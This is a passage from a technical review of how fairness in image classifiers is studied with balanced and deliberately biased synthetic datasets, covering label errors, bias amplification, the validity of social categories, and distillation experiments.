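The first is correct attribute labels. Errors in labels for the sensitive attribute hide part of a fairness gap. Suppose two groups are equally large and a share $e$ of people in each carry the wrong group label at random. Each labelled group then contains some members of the other, and the measured gap in positive predictions is

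$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4. The measured effect of a training method shrinks in the same proportion, so it is easier to miss. Trifeature's labels contain no such errors, while labelling a face in a photograph as "young" depends on someone's judgment.

More realistic synthetic images may lose this advantage. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a large dataset of synthetic faces built to avoid the skew of existing collections. Its test set samples evenly from combinations of labels used by FairFace, a classifier that estimates attributes such as age and race. If FairFace mislabels faces, a set balanced by its labels won't actually be balanced.

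Because researchers draw the images, they can also change one attribute and keep everything else the same. They can draw a striped triangle in red, then again in blue at the same angle and in the same place. If the model's prediction changes, the colour caused the change. Researchers can't do this with age in photographs of faces, because they can't photograph the same smile on the same face 30 years older with the same light, hair and background.

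Even without such pairs, a comparison between groups is easier to interpret on Trifeature than on photographs. Because the set is balanced and the angles and positions are random, red and blue images differ systematically only in colour. With enough images, the gap between the groups equals the average effect of changing the colour. In photographs, the gap between young and older faces also includes the effects of other differences, such as make-up or glasses.

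Finally, a program can supply as many images as a study needs. Suppose a model's true positive rate is 90% in both of two groups. With 100 positive test images per group, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} \approx 0.042$$

or 4.2 percentage points, so a measured gap of several points could easily be luck. With 10,000 positive images per group, the standard error falls to 0.42 points.

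Larger datasets also help researchers separate the effect of a group's share of the data from that of its absolute size. When Farrand and colleagues reduced the share of men to 0.1% of 30,000 images, only 30 men remained. The harm could have come from men's small share or from the model having too few images of men to learn from. With a program that draws the images, researchers could keep the smaller group at 3,000 images and make the larger group a thousand times bigger.

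### How balanced CelebA was

CelebA was still only partly balanced after Mohammadshahi and Ioannou evened out smiling and non-smiling faces overall, because the smiling rates of the two age groups differed (61,793 of 121,558 faces in one and 16,287 of 34,602 in the other). Even a perfect classifier would therefore have a DPD of about 3.8 points for age on those images.

The imbalance is larger for gender, which Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also used as a sensitive attribute. In their counts, the smiling rates of men and women differ by 13.9 points, so a perfect classifier would have a DPD of 13.9 points.

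In the private-training experiment, Farrand and colleagues made half of each set smiling overall and treated smiling and gender as unrelated, but the 13.9-point difference suggests that the two are related in CelebA. Unless Farrand and colleagues also balanced smiling within each gender, changing the share of men may have changed how strongly gender predicted smiling.

Researchers could balance CelebA more strictly by discarding photographs. To make the four combinations of age and smiling equally common, they would have to cut each to the size of the smallest, which has 16,287 photographs. That would leave 65,148 of the 156,160 training photographs, or 42%. Gender and most of the other attributes would still be uneven. CelebA has labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, which can combine in $2^{40}$ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. A collection of roughly 200,000 photographs can't contain every combination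 once, let alone equally often. Researchers can strictly balance Trifeature because it has only 1,000 combinations.

### Unfairness across 12,600 models

The largest precedent for studying fairness on balanced synthetic data is *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019), which predates Trifeature. It examines whether a model can treat groups unevenly even when the target and sensitive attributes are independent. Its focus is general-purpose representations, which are compact descriptions of images that other people later use for tasks the original developers may not have foreseen. Those developers may not know which attribute will be sensitive and may have no labels for it.

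The study had three stages.

1. Locatello and colleagues took 12,600 models that had already learned to compress images into short lists of numbers, without any labels. The models came from six training methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it.
2. They chose one attribute as the target and trained a classifier to predict it from the compressed images, using 10,000 labelled examples. A different attribute served as the sensitive one, and the classifier received no labels for it. They repeated this for every possible pair of attributes, which required more than 90,000 classifiers.
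3. They set the sensitive attribute to each of its values in turn and measured how much the distribution of predictions changed.

Four of the seven datasets were dSprites, which contains simple two-dimensional shapes, and three variants of it with added noise, colours or backgrounds. The other three, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, contain images of objects. For all seven, the researchers knew every attribute and had access to the process that generated the images.

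Their unfairness score compares the overall distribution of predictions $\hat{y}$ with the distribution when the sensitive attribute $s$ has a particular value, then averages over the values:

$$\text{unfairness} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} TV\big(p(\hat{y}),\, p(\hat{y} \mid s)\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of values, and $TV$, the total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose two groups of equal size receive positive predictions 60% and 40% of the time. The overall rate is 50% and each group is 10 points from it, so the score is 0.10, half the DPD of 0.20. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) later used the same score.

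On five of the seven datasets, some models reached an unfairness of 15% to 25%. For two equal groups, a score of 25% would mean a DPD of 50 points, but this conversion is only a rough guide because many attributes in these datasets have more than two values. Each model's score is an average over many pairs of attributes, so some pairs were probably worse.

Scores varied considerably between models trained on the same dataset, so the variation had to come from the models and their training, including random differences between runs. This is good evidence that a large gap doesn't require an imbalance. The study isn't a clean test of any one training method, because Locatello and colleagues focused on disentanglement, a property of the resulting representations, rather than on which of the six methods was fairest.

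A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers describes only one attribute. A classifier for shape can then ignore the number for colour, but if both attributes affect both numbers, colour can easily influence its predictions. Locatello and colleagues measured disentanglement with six scores, and five of them tended to be higher in fairer models on every dataset. The strongest link was with DCI Disentanglement, which measures whether each number is useful for predicting just one attribute.

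Accuracy could explain this link, because more disentangled models also tended to be more accurate, and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to be uneven. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \text{average score of the five nearest models}$$

Adjusting both unfairness and disentanglement in this way weakened the link, but it mostly remained. The exceptions were one of the six scores, which was unreliable throughout, and several other scores on SmallNORB and Shapes3D.

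They also tested whether accuracy could help people choose a fair model when they have no labels for the sensitive attribute. In 84.2% of comparisons, the most accurate classifier for a task was fairer than one chosen at random from the same group of models. The pool was large and the models varied widely in quality, so accuracy may not work as well for choosing among a few good ones.

None of this proves that disentanglement causes fairness, since the models also differed in other ways. The 2019 paper concludes that disentangled representations allow people to train fairer classifiers regardless of accuracy, but its first author's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021), concludes only that they might help.

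### When the best possible predictor is unfair

Locatello and colleagues also proved that a gap can appear on balanced data without any fault in the model. In their theorem, a predictor is perfect if it gives each label the probability that the label really has, given the image $x$:

$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$$

The theorem is that when the target attribute $y$ and the sensitive attribute $s$ are mixed together in the image, a perfect predictor needn't satisfy demographic parity, even if $y$ and $s$ are independent. Such a predictor can still make mistakes if the image leaves some doubt about $y$.

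The proof uses an example in which both attributes are 0 or 1 and the image shows only the smaller of the two, $x = \min(y, s)$. Masks give a concrete version of it. Let $y = 1$ mean that a person is smiling and $s = 1$ that they aren't wearing a mask, so a smile is visible only if both are 1. Take 400 people, 100 in each combination. The 100 unmasked people who are smiling have a visible smile, and the predictor correctly gives them a smiling probability of 1. The other 300 all look the same to it. Since 100 of them are smiling, it gives each a probability of 1/3. The rates of positive predictions are then

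$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{no mask}) = \frac{100 \times 1 + 100 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{200} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{mask}) = \frac{1}{3}$$

Half of each group is smiling, yet the DPD is 1/3. In general, if a share $b$ of people are smiling and a share $q$ are unmasked, it is

$$\text{DPD} = \frac{b(1-b)}{1-qb}$$

which is zero only if everyone is smiling or nobody is. This predictor makes positive predictions at random with the stated probabilities. If it always chose the more likely label instead, it would predict a smile for half of the unmasked people and none of the masked ones, and the DPD would rise to 1/2.

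The theorem shows only that demographic parity can fail. Locatello and colleagues describe their example as a worst case and warn that real data may satisfy further conditions that rule it out. They add that in such cases there may be no representation of the images that allows both accurate and fair predictions. The theorem also makes their experimental results harder to interpret, because the unfairness scores don't separate gaps caused by ambiguous images from those caused by imperfect classifiers.

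This kind of ambiguity arises only when images hide the target attribute more in one group than in another. If every image reveals the target completely, a perfect predictor is always right, and its DPD is zero if the target and group attributes are independent. Trifeature nearly meets this condition for shape, since every shape is entirely inside the frame. In Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's comparison between colours, the larger network identified the shape in every test image, so the images can't have been ambiguous. Any gap in the smaller network's results in that comparison must come from its own mistakes, apart from any effect of an uneven mix of test images.

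## The case against drawing fairness conclusions from balanced shapes

A training method that changes a network's accuracy gap between red and blue shapes may not change how evenly a network treats people. Sceptics can object to inferring one from the other because balanced data lack the usual causes of unfairness, colours aren't social groups, and groups of equal size can still differ in how hard they are for a network to classify.

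### Harm that needs unequal data

Much real unfairness comes from unequal group sizes, correlations and faulty labels. Trifeature has none of these, so a method that causes harm only when they are present will look harmless when tested on it.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, measured an effect that depends on a correlation between group and label. They took standard sets of small images, randomly labelled half of the classes positive and half negative, and inverted some of the images to form one group, with the rest as the other. They inverted a share $\tfrac{1}{2} - \epsilon$ of the positive images and $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$ of the negative ones, so $\epsilon$ sets how strongly group and label are correlated. At $\epsilon = 0$ they are unrelated. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, 40% of the inverted images are positive, compared with 60% of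 the others. If a network predicts "positive" for 35% of the inverted images and 65% of the others, it has amplified the bias in the data by 5 percentage points in each group.

On a set of clothing pictures, ResNet-18 amplified the bias at every intermediate strength but not at $\epsilon = 0$, which is partly true by definition because a network can't amplify a bias that isn't there. The results for network size are more informative. On CIFAR-100, amplification increased when Hall and colleagues made the network either larger or smaller than a certain size. They suggest that a small network has to rely on features that are easy to extract, and inversion is very easy to recognise. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

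Colour is the easiest Trifeature attribute to decode, so a small student model might rely on it if it predicted shape. Distillation might make that reliance stronger or weaker. A balanced study can't measure this effect, because colour doesn't help the student predict shape when the two are independent.

Faulty labels can also determine whether a training choice affects fairness. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained networks to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 5% of the red training labels and 25% of the green ones. The performance gap between the colours was much larger when they trained a separate network for each colour than when they trained one network on both. The cleaner red labels had evidently helped the shared network classify green digits. With correct labels, neither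 approach should produce much of a gap, because the two groups differ only in colour. A study on balanced, correctly labelled digits would therefore probably conclude that one shared network is no fairer than two separate ones.

Some labels record the wrong quantity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that American health-care organisations use to choose patients for extra help. Many of these models predict the cost of a patient's care and treat it as a measure of need. But Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria while predicting the wrong thing. This can't happen on Trifeature,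 because a triangle's label is correct by construction.

Defenders of balanced data can accept all of this, since they are asking only whether a method has an effect of its own.

Sometimes a finding of no effect on balanced data also holds on imbalanced data. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) compared private and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten equally large classes. The private model had an overall accuracy of 81%, against 93% for the ordinary one. The paper found no evidence that privacy widened the gaps between classes when the two kinds of model had equal overall accuracy. Varying the share of cats in the training data strongly affected accuracy on cats, but the ratio of cat accuracy to overall accuracy was still similar under private and ordinary training.

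This seems to conflict with the widening gaps that Farrand and colleagues found on CelebA, possibly because they didn't compare models at equal accuracy. In their experiment with 10% men, the strictest privacy level cut accuracy from about 92% to 71%. Yet until the imbalance became extreme, the gap between women and men was closer to the gap without privacy at that level than at any other privacy level. They suggest that a model can become so inaccurate that it performs almost equally badly for everyone. CIFAR-10's classes aren't groups of people, so the two studies don't test quite the same thing.

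### Colours and social groups

In Trifeature, a program sets each shape's colour, so everyone who has the program will agree on which triangles are red. Race, gender and age group are much harder to define and record.

Jacobs and Wallach borrow the ideas of constructs and construct validity from the social sciences. A construct is an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers can't observe directly, so they measure something else in its place, such as income. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurement captures the construct. Income captures socioeconomic status imperfectly, since an artist with a low income may have great wealth. Jacobs and Wallach call race and gender "essentially contested", meaning that people understand them in several ways that can conflict and that vary between cultures and over time. They recommend that people report their own race and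 gender where possible, but in image datasets a stranger usually assigns these labels by looking at a photograph.

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether race labels mean the same thing in different datasets. They used four face datasets made for fairness research, all with categories equivalent to Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset to predict the race label, then tested each model on all four.

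| Trained on | Accuracy on the same collection | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Khan and Fu tested whether the drops occurred only because each collection contains unfamiliar faces. They divided each collection into thirds and trained a network on each third. For three of the four collections, these networks agreed with one another more than networks trained on different whole collections did, even though they were trained on far fewer faces. This suggests that the rules for assigning race differ between the collections.

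Agreement also varied between ethnic groups. Khan and Fu measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.96 for Korean faces and 0.94 for Icelandic faces, but 0.49 for Sardinian faces and 0.35 for Balochi faces. These values are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 faces, but the differences are large. A researcher who measures a gap between "White" and "South Asian" faces could find a different gap in another collection, even with the same model.

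Errors in group labels are also more troublesome when they aren't random. Random errors shrink a measured gap, as the previous section showed, but systematic ones can create a gap from nothing. Suppose a dataset has 100 young and 100 older people, and half of each group is smiling. Annotators think a smile makes people look younger, so they label 10 of the 50 smiling older people as young and everyone else correctly. The "young" group now has 110 people, 60 of them smiling, and the "older" group has 90, of whom 40 are smiling. A perfect smile detector then has a DPD of

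$$\frac{60}{110} - \frac{40}{90} \approx 0.545 - 0.444 = 0.101$$

or about 10 points, although the real groups smile equally often.

Social groups are also correlated with many other attributes. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict the annotated gender of people in two large photograph collections, COCO and OpenImages, after removing various kinds of information. They measured performance by AUC, where random guessing scores 50%. On COCO, the AUC was 93.4% with the whole photograph and 70.8% when a rectangle completely hid the person. A classifier given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each photograph reached 58.0%. One likely reason is that many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups.

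Both collections contain more men than women, but Meister and colleagues got similar results for the occluded photographs when they balanced the numbers. A gap between women and men in photographs may therefore come partly from differences in framing and setting, such as close-ups versus sports fields. Trifeature is useful for experiments because it separates colour from everything else, but colour is a poor model of gender for the same reason.

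Some critics would object even if researchers could separate the attributes perfectly. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that fairness research wrongly treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a product of institutions and relations between people. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) adds that societies have constructed racial categories as unequal ones, so inequality is part of what the categories mean. Trifeature's colours have no such history, and a researcher could swap the names "red" and "blue" without changing anything important. According to *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), people can't meaningfully debate whether an algorithm is fair until they have specified what kind of thing the groups are.

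The natural reply is that a network receives only pixels and labels, so the history of a racial category can affect what the network learns only through the images, the labels and how often each occurs. Researchers can study how a training method responds to a difference between images even if that difference has no social meaning. A method that widens gaps between arbitrary visual groups could also widen gaps between groups of people who differ visually.

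That reply supports research into mechanisms, but it doesn't justify calling the result a finding about fairness to women or Black people. Misclassifying a blue triangle harms nobody, and Jacobs and Wallach treat the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity. The problem extends beyond fairness research. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models as evidence that many lack construct validity. The remedy it describes is to define the concept precisely before designing the test. For Trifeature, a suitably narrow concept would be the difference in a network's error rates between groups of images that differ in one visible attribute.

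### Equal counts and unequal difficulty

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) shows that one group can be harder for a network to learn than another even when the groups are the same size and unrelated to the labels. Training on both groups together can then make the performance gap larger than the difference in difficulty would suggest.

They measure this in two stages. First they train a separate model on each group and subtract the two test accuracies, which gives the estimated disparity $\tilde{d}$. Then they train one model on both groups and again subtract its accuracy on one group from its accuracy on the other, which gives the observed disparity $d$. The amplification factor is their ratio:

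$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde{d}}$$

Suppose a small network trained only on red Trifeature images recognises 96% of red shapes, and one trained only on blue images recognises 90% of blue shapes, so $\tilde{d}$ is 6 points. A network trained on both colours recognises 95% of red shapes and 87% of blue ones, so $d$ is 8 points and $k$ is 8/6, or about 1.33. Blue shapes are harder to recognise even for a network trained only on blue images, and joint training widens the gap by 2 points.

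Bell and Sagun tested this on photographs by building a task from the broad categories of CIFAR-100. They first found which pairs of categories ResNet-18 could tell apart most and least accurately. They then combined an easy pair and a hard pair into one task with two labels.

| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy group | Flowers | Aquatic mammals |
| Hard group | Carnivores | Medium-sized mammals |

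The network has to give flowers and carnivores the same label, which is odd, but the design is balanced. The groups are equally large, and each is split evenly between the labels.

Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 on this task ten times, each with a different split of training and test images. It learned the easy group faster and eventually classified every training image in both groups correctly, but it remained less accurate on the hard group's test images. The observed disparity peaked after a few training steps, then fell slightly and levelled off above the estimated disparity. Most of the excess came from lower accuracy on the hard group. The joint model had more training images than either separate model, but its average accuracy was lower, so the amount of data doesn't explain the larger gap. The researchers found similar results with pictures of clothing and handwritten letters, although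 the final amplification on letters was slight.

The researchers then sampled 30 such tasks and used regression to estimate $k$ for different models. The amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler image network. If these margins are standard errors, as in the study's charts, ResNet-18 is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1, while LeNet is 4 below it. This test therefore gives stronger evidence that LeNet shrinks gaps than that ResNet-18 enlarges them. LeNet's result is not a good reason to prefer it, though, because the simpler models were inaccurate overall and may just have done badly on both groups.

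Several training and design choices affected ResNet-18's amplification factor:

- **Width.** Making the network wider reduced the factor to almost 1.
- **Training time.** The factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early could leave a larger gap.
- **Weight decay.** This common technique, which penalises large weights, had almost no effect.
- **Gradient penalty.** Penalising how sharply the output changes with the input brought the factor below 1 at every setting tested.

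In distillation, a student might have a larger gap than its teacher on balanced data simply because it is narrower.

Theory suggests that amplification can occur on balanced data. Subramonian and colleagues derived the errors of simplified linear models trained on two equally large groups, with no misleading correlation between features and labels. The groups differed in how much their features varied and in the rules their labels followed. The formulas predict that joint training can produce a larger error gap between the groups than separate training, and simulations closely matched them. But in models with more parameters than training examples, amplification generally grew with longer training, whereas Bell and Sagun saw it decline after an early peak. This disagreement makes it hard to predict how training time will affect a new network.

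### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun also looked for amplification in two sets of real photographs. One of them, FairFace, contains 97,698 faces, which annotators sorted into seven racial categories and nine age bands. Bell and Sagun discarded images until every racial category had the same number of faces and the same mix of ages, then trained ResNet-18 to predict the age band. The network was least accurate on faces annotated as Black. In all but one comparison between this group and another, the accuracy gap was larger than predicted from separate training. In comparisons with faces annotated as white, the gaps were smaller than predicted.

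The balance in FairFace also depends on the choice of categories, since a dataset can be balanced across the groups it includes while excluding others. According to Bell and Sagun, FairFace's creators left out Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they had too few pictures of these groups.

The other dataset, Dollar Street, has 23,724 photographs from homes around the world, in 138 classes of object. Bell and Sagun divided it into four groups by household income and equalised the number of photographs in each. They trained a simple classifier on features from a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The gaps between the poorest quarter and the others were consistently larger than predicted from training on each group separately, while the gaps between the richest quarter and the two middle quarters were slightly smaller than predicted.

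Dollar Street is weaker evidence than FairFace because the researchers couldn't match the mix of objects across incomes, so the data weren't strictly balanced. ImageNet also under-represents many parts of the world, which could make photographs from poorer homes harder for the network. Bell and Sagun argue that this could explain the gap between income groups but not why joint training enlarges it.

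They then tried to reduce the gaps on FairFace. Restoring the discarded Black-annotated faces made that group about 1.6 times as large as each of the others and reduced its gap with all of them. Keeping the balanced set but using its Black-annotated faces twice as often in training also helped, though less. The balanced training set therefore gave less even results than one that deliberately favoured the group on which the network performed worst.

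Balance can still be useful. *FairFace* (2019) compared models trained on different collections, and the model trained on its own collection had the smallest accuracy gap between groups defined by race and gender. A model trained on another collection, LFWA+, had a gap of 32 points between men and women. But the collections also differed in size and in where the pictures came from. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) found that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer classifiers, and it also suggests this is because some groups are harder to learn.

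### What unequal difficulty means for Trifeature

Trifeature's colours and textures may differ in difficulty too. A network trained to recognise shapes might make more errors when the shape is striped, or when its colour contrasts weakly with the background. These differences could cause a performance gap even though each of the ten colours has 10,000 images, because balancing the dataset only rules out unequal numbers as the cause.

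Researchers can't reliably tell which colours are hard by inspecting the images. Bell and Sagun compared ten models on CIFAR-100 and found that the difficult pairs of categories were only partly the same from model to model. A simple measure, the distance between the categories' average images, explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. Researchers can adjust Trifeature's colours until they are equally easy for one network, but they may not be equally easy for another.

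Researchers can still compare distilled and non-distilled students. Unequal difficulty can even help, because it gives a method a gap to widen or narrow. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) provides an example with classes instead of groups. On CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class, ordinary training gave 91.4% accuracy on cars and 62.5% on cats. A modified training method raised these to 92.1% and 71.6%, narrowing the gap from 28.9 to 20.5 points.

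Difficulty does affect what such a change means. In the example with red and blue shapes, the non-distilled student had an estimated disparity of 6 points and an observed disparity of 8. Suppose a distilled student has an observed disparity of 6. If its estimated disparity is also 6, distillation has stopped joint training from enlarging the disparity, but blue is as hard as before. If its estimated disparity is 4.5, $k$ is still 1.33, and distillation has made blue easier relative to red. The observed disparity is the same in both cases, so researchers would need to train students on each colour separately to tell which case applies.

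Researchers using Trifeature could draw extra images so that each single-colour model trains on as many images as the joint model. They should also report the difference $d - \tilde{d}$ between the observed and estimated disparities, alongside their ratio, the amplification factor. If the estimated disparity is 0.1 points and the observed disparity is 0.3, the amplification factor is 3, but the gap has grown by only 0.2 points.

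## The case for planting a known bias in the data

Some researchers add a planted bias to a synthetic dataset, meaning an imbalance or correlation whose strength they choose, to detect harm that a balanced test would miss. By repeating an experiment at several strengths, they can plot each method's fairness gap against the strength of the bias. Two methods might both have a gap of 2 points on balanced data and 4 points under a weak correlation, then differ by 15 points under a strong one. Hall and colleagues' measurements of bias amplification at different values of $\epsilon$ form such a curve. Most researchers who built datasets for this purpose have tested only a few strengths.

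### Correlated shapes and digits

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, planted a correlation in dSprites, the simple white shapes that Locatello and colleagues also used. In the original images, shape, size, angle and position are all unrelated. A classifier can then be accurate and have a low DPD at the same time, so there is no trade-off to study. For their version, DSpritesUnfair, Creager and colleagues drew each pair of shape and horizontal position with a probability proportional to

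$$\frac{i_S}{3} + \left(\frac{i_X}{32}\right)^3$$

where $i_S$ numbers the three shapes (square, ellipse, heart) and $i_X$ the 32 positions from left to right. The task was to predict whether a shape was in the right-hand part of the image, and one of the sensitive attributes was whether it was a square.

The formula fixes the bias exactly, but its strength depends on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. If it starts at 0, 92% of squares and 61% of the other shapes are on the right, so a perfect classifier has a DPD of 31 points. If it starts at 1, the shares are 67% and 58%, and the DPD is 9 points. Either way, shapes with higher numbers are less likely to be on the right, although the paper describes the correlation as positive. This happens because the formula adds its two terms, so position makes less difference when a high shape number already makes a pair common. Researchers who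 plant a bias should also measure its strength in the images they actually drew.

Creager and colleagues were testing their own method, FFVAE, a variational autoencoder that reserves one number for each sensitive attribute and is designed to keep the other numbers independent of it. Deleting the reserved number should then remove the attribute. When the groups were defined by size, which was unrelated to position, every method combined high accuracy with a low DPD. When they were defined by shape, the comparison methods reduced the DPD by at most about 0.05, while FFVAE removed almost all of the DPD and lost very little accuracy.

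That small loss is partly due to the design. If the test images have the same correlation, even a perfect classifier must make mistakes to bring its DPD to zero, and it makes the fewest by misclassifying members of the smaller group. With numbering from 0, squares make up 14% of the images, so cutting their rate of positive predictions from 92% to 61% lowers accuracy by about 0.14 × 0.31, or 4 points. If the two groups were the same size, the same cut would lower accuracy by about 16 points.

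*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced CI-MNIST, a dataset with more settings to adjust. A network classifies handwritten digits as even or odd, and a red or blue background defines the group. The researchers choose the share of blue backgrounds separately for even and odd digits. Setting both shares to 1% makes the blue group rare, while setting them to 1% and 99% ties colour almost completely to the label. A small box in the top left or top right of each image is a second attribute that can be correlated with the label. The test set is always balanced, so a perfect classifier has a demographic parity difference (DPD) of zero however biased the training images are.

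Reddy and colleagues trained about 3,000 models, using two ordinary networks and seven variants of three bias mitigation methods, including FFVAE. Results became less even as they reduced the share of blue backgrounds from 50% to 10%, 1% and 0.1%. They worsened more when the researchers tied colour to the label, and the stronger of the two correlations did more harm. The box takes up much less of the image than the background, and tying its position to the label had less effect, even when that position defined the groups.

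The experiments also separated a group's share of the data from its absolute size, which Farrand and colleagues couldn't do with 30 photographs of men. Blue images stayed at 0.1% while the whole dataset was made up to 1,000 times larger. A variant of LAFTR, one of the mitigation methods, improved as the number of blue images grew, so a shortage of examples had caused part of its problem. The ordinary convolutional network improved little with the extra images, which suggests that the imbalance itself was causing its problem.

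Reddy and colleagues used the Adult census records for comparison with natural data. They couldn't set a correlation there, so they looked for an age cut-off that produced one. The closest match put 6% of high earners and 36% of everyone else in the disadvantaged age group. The trends were the same as on the digits, although no cut-off could reproduce the most extreme settings. The results on both datasets somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because the researchers reported the best test result for each measure across all training settings. A method's reported accuracy and fairness may therefore come from different models.

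### Photographs with and without colour

CIFAR-10S is a dataset of real photographs with a planted bias. In the version used in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 80% of the training pictures in five of CIFAR-10's classes are greyscale and 20% are in colour. The proportions are reversed in the other five, so half of all the training pictures are greyscale. Every test picture appears in both versions, so a difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the colour. Some of the difference may have a cause other than the planted correlation, because a greyscale picture also contains less information.

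Jung and colleagues gave the student the same type of network as the teacher and trained both on the same pictures, so the teacher can also serve as the non-distilled student. For each class, they measured the gap in accuracy between colour and greyscale pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap in any class |
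|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone (the teacher) | 79.6 | 15.6 | 31.3 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.3 | 15.5 | 34.1 |
| Balanced sampling, no teacher | 82.7 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Fair distillation with the teacher removed | 82.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Fair distillation | 82.8 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

Ordinary distillation left the average gap almost unchanged and widened the largest gap by 2.8 points. The largest of ten gaps can easily shift between runs, and the comparison doesn't show how much it varied, so this is weak evidence that distillation adds to the bias.

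Jung and colleagues proposed fair distillation, which pulls the student's internal features for each group towards the teacher's features averaged over both groups. The method also samples the training pictures so that every combination of class and group is equally common in each batch. That sampling alone produced most of the improvement. Removing the teacher raised the largest gap by only 0.1 points, so the teacher contributed almost nothing to fairness on this dataset.

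In another experiment, the teacher was fair because it had trained on every picture in both colour and greyscale, but the students still trained on the skewed set. When a student learned to match the teacher's features for each picture, its accuracy improved but its gap remained large. The gap fell most when the student instead matched the average of the teacher's features for the two versions. A fair teacher evidently doesn't protect a student from biased training data by default.

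### Simulated brain scans

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, planted biases in images with millions of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Their tool, SimBA, starts with an average brain and warps it in ways learned from 50 real scans. A warp of the whole brain creates a new "patient", and a local warp represents a disease. A second local warp marks the patient as a member of the bias group. The researchers put this second warp in 70% of the 1,000 scans with the disease and 30% of the 1,002 without it, so a network could use it as a clue to the disease.

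They made three versions of a dataset with the same patients. One had no bias warp, one had a warp next to the diseased region, and one had a warp on the opposite side of the brain. They trained the same network on each version from the same five random starting points. Compared with the version without a warp, the gap in true positive rates grew by 22.1 points when the warp was near the disease and 17.4 points when it was far away.

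Overall accuracy also rose, from 84.8% to 87.7% and 86.8% in the two biased models. The test scans had the same 70/30 split as the training scans, so the shortcut worked on them too. Anyone choosing a model by accuracy would have picked a biased one.

Stanley and colleagues then compared three ways of reducing the gap. Reweighing gives each training scan a weight that depends on its group $a$ and label $y$:

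$$w(a, y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}$$

About 35% of the scans had both the disease and the bias warp. If the two were unrelated, 25% would, so reweighing gives those scans a weight of 25/35, or 0.71. Scans with the disease but no bias warp get 25/15, or 1.67. Reweighing brought the added gap in true positive rates to within one percentage point of zero in both biased versions.

Unlearning trains a network until the group can't be decoded from its internal activations. It succeeded, but 12.2 points of the added gap remained when the warp was near the disease. Reddy and colleagues saw the reverse on CI-MNIST, where mitigation often made results more even while leaving the sensitive attribute easier to decode than in an ordinary network. Researchers therefore can't use decodability as a substitute for measuring the gap.

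The third approach, a separate network for each group, shows why an unbiased version of the same data is useful. With the warp near the disease, the two networks had true positive rates of 92.7% and 72.1%, about as far apart as with no mitigation. But separate networks had a similar gap of 22.9 points on the version without the warp, so the warp wasn't responsible. Each network had trained on an uneven mix of sick and healthy patients, because disease was much more common in one group than in the other. With real scans, some unknown difference between the groups could have explained the gap equally well.

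Stanley and colleagues used only one network design and one correlation strength. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues, 2026) used SimBA to compare a strong bias with a weak one. The network had to outline the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain, and the bias warp distorted that structure in one group, so the planted difference between the groups was in the target itself. Each group's score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1, and the gap is the sum of the two groups' distances from the overall average.

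| Training scans | Gap, strong bias | Gap, weak bias |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted only | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Half of each | 0.04 | 0.01 |
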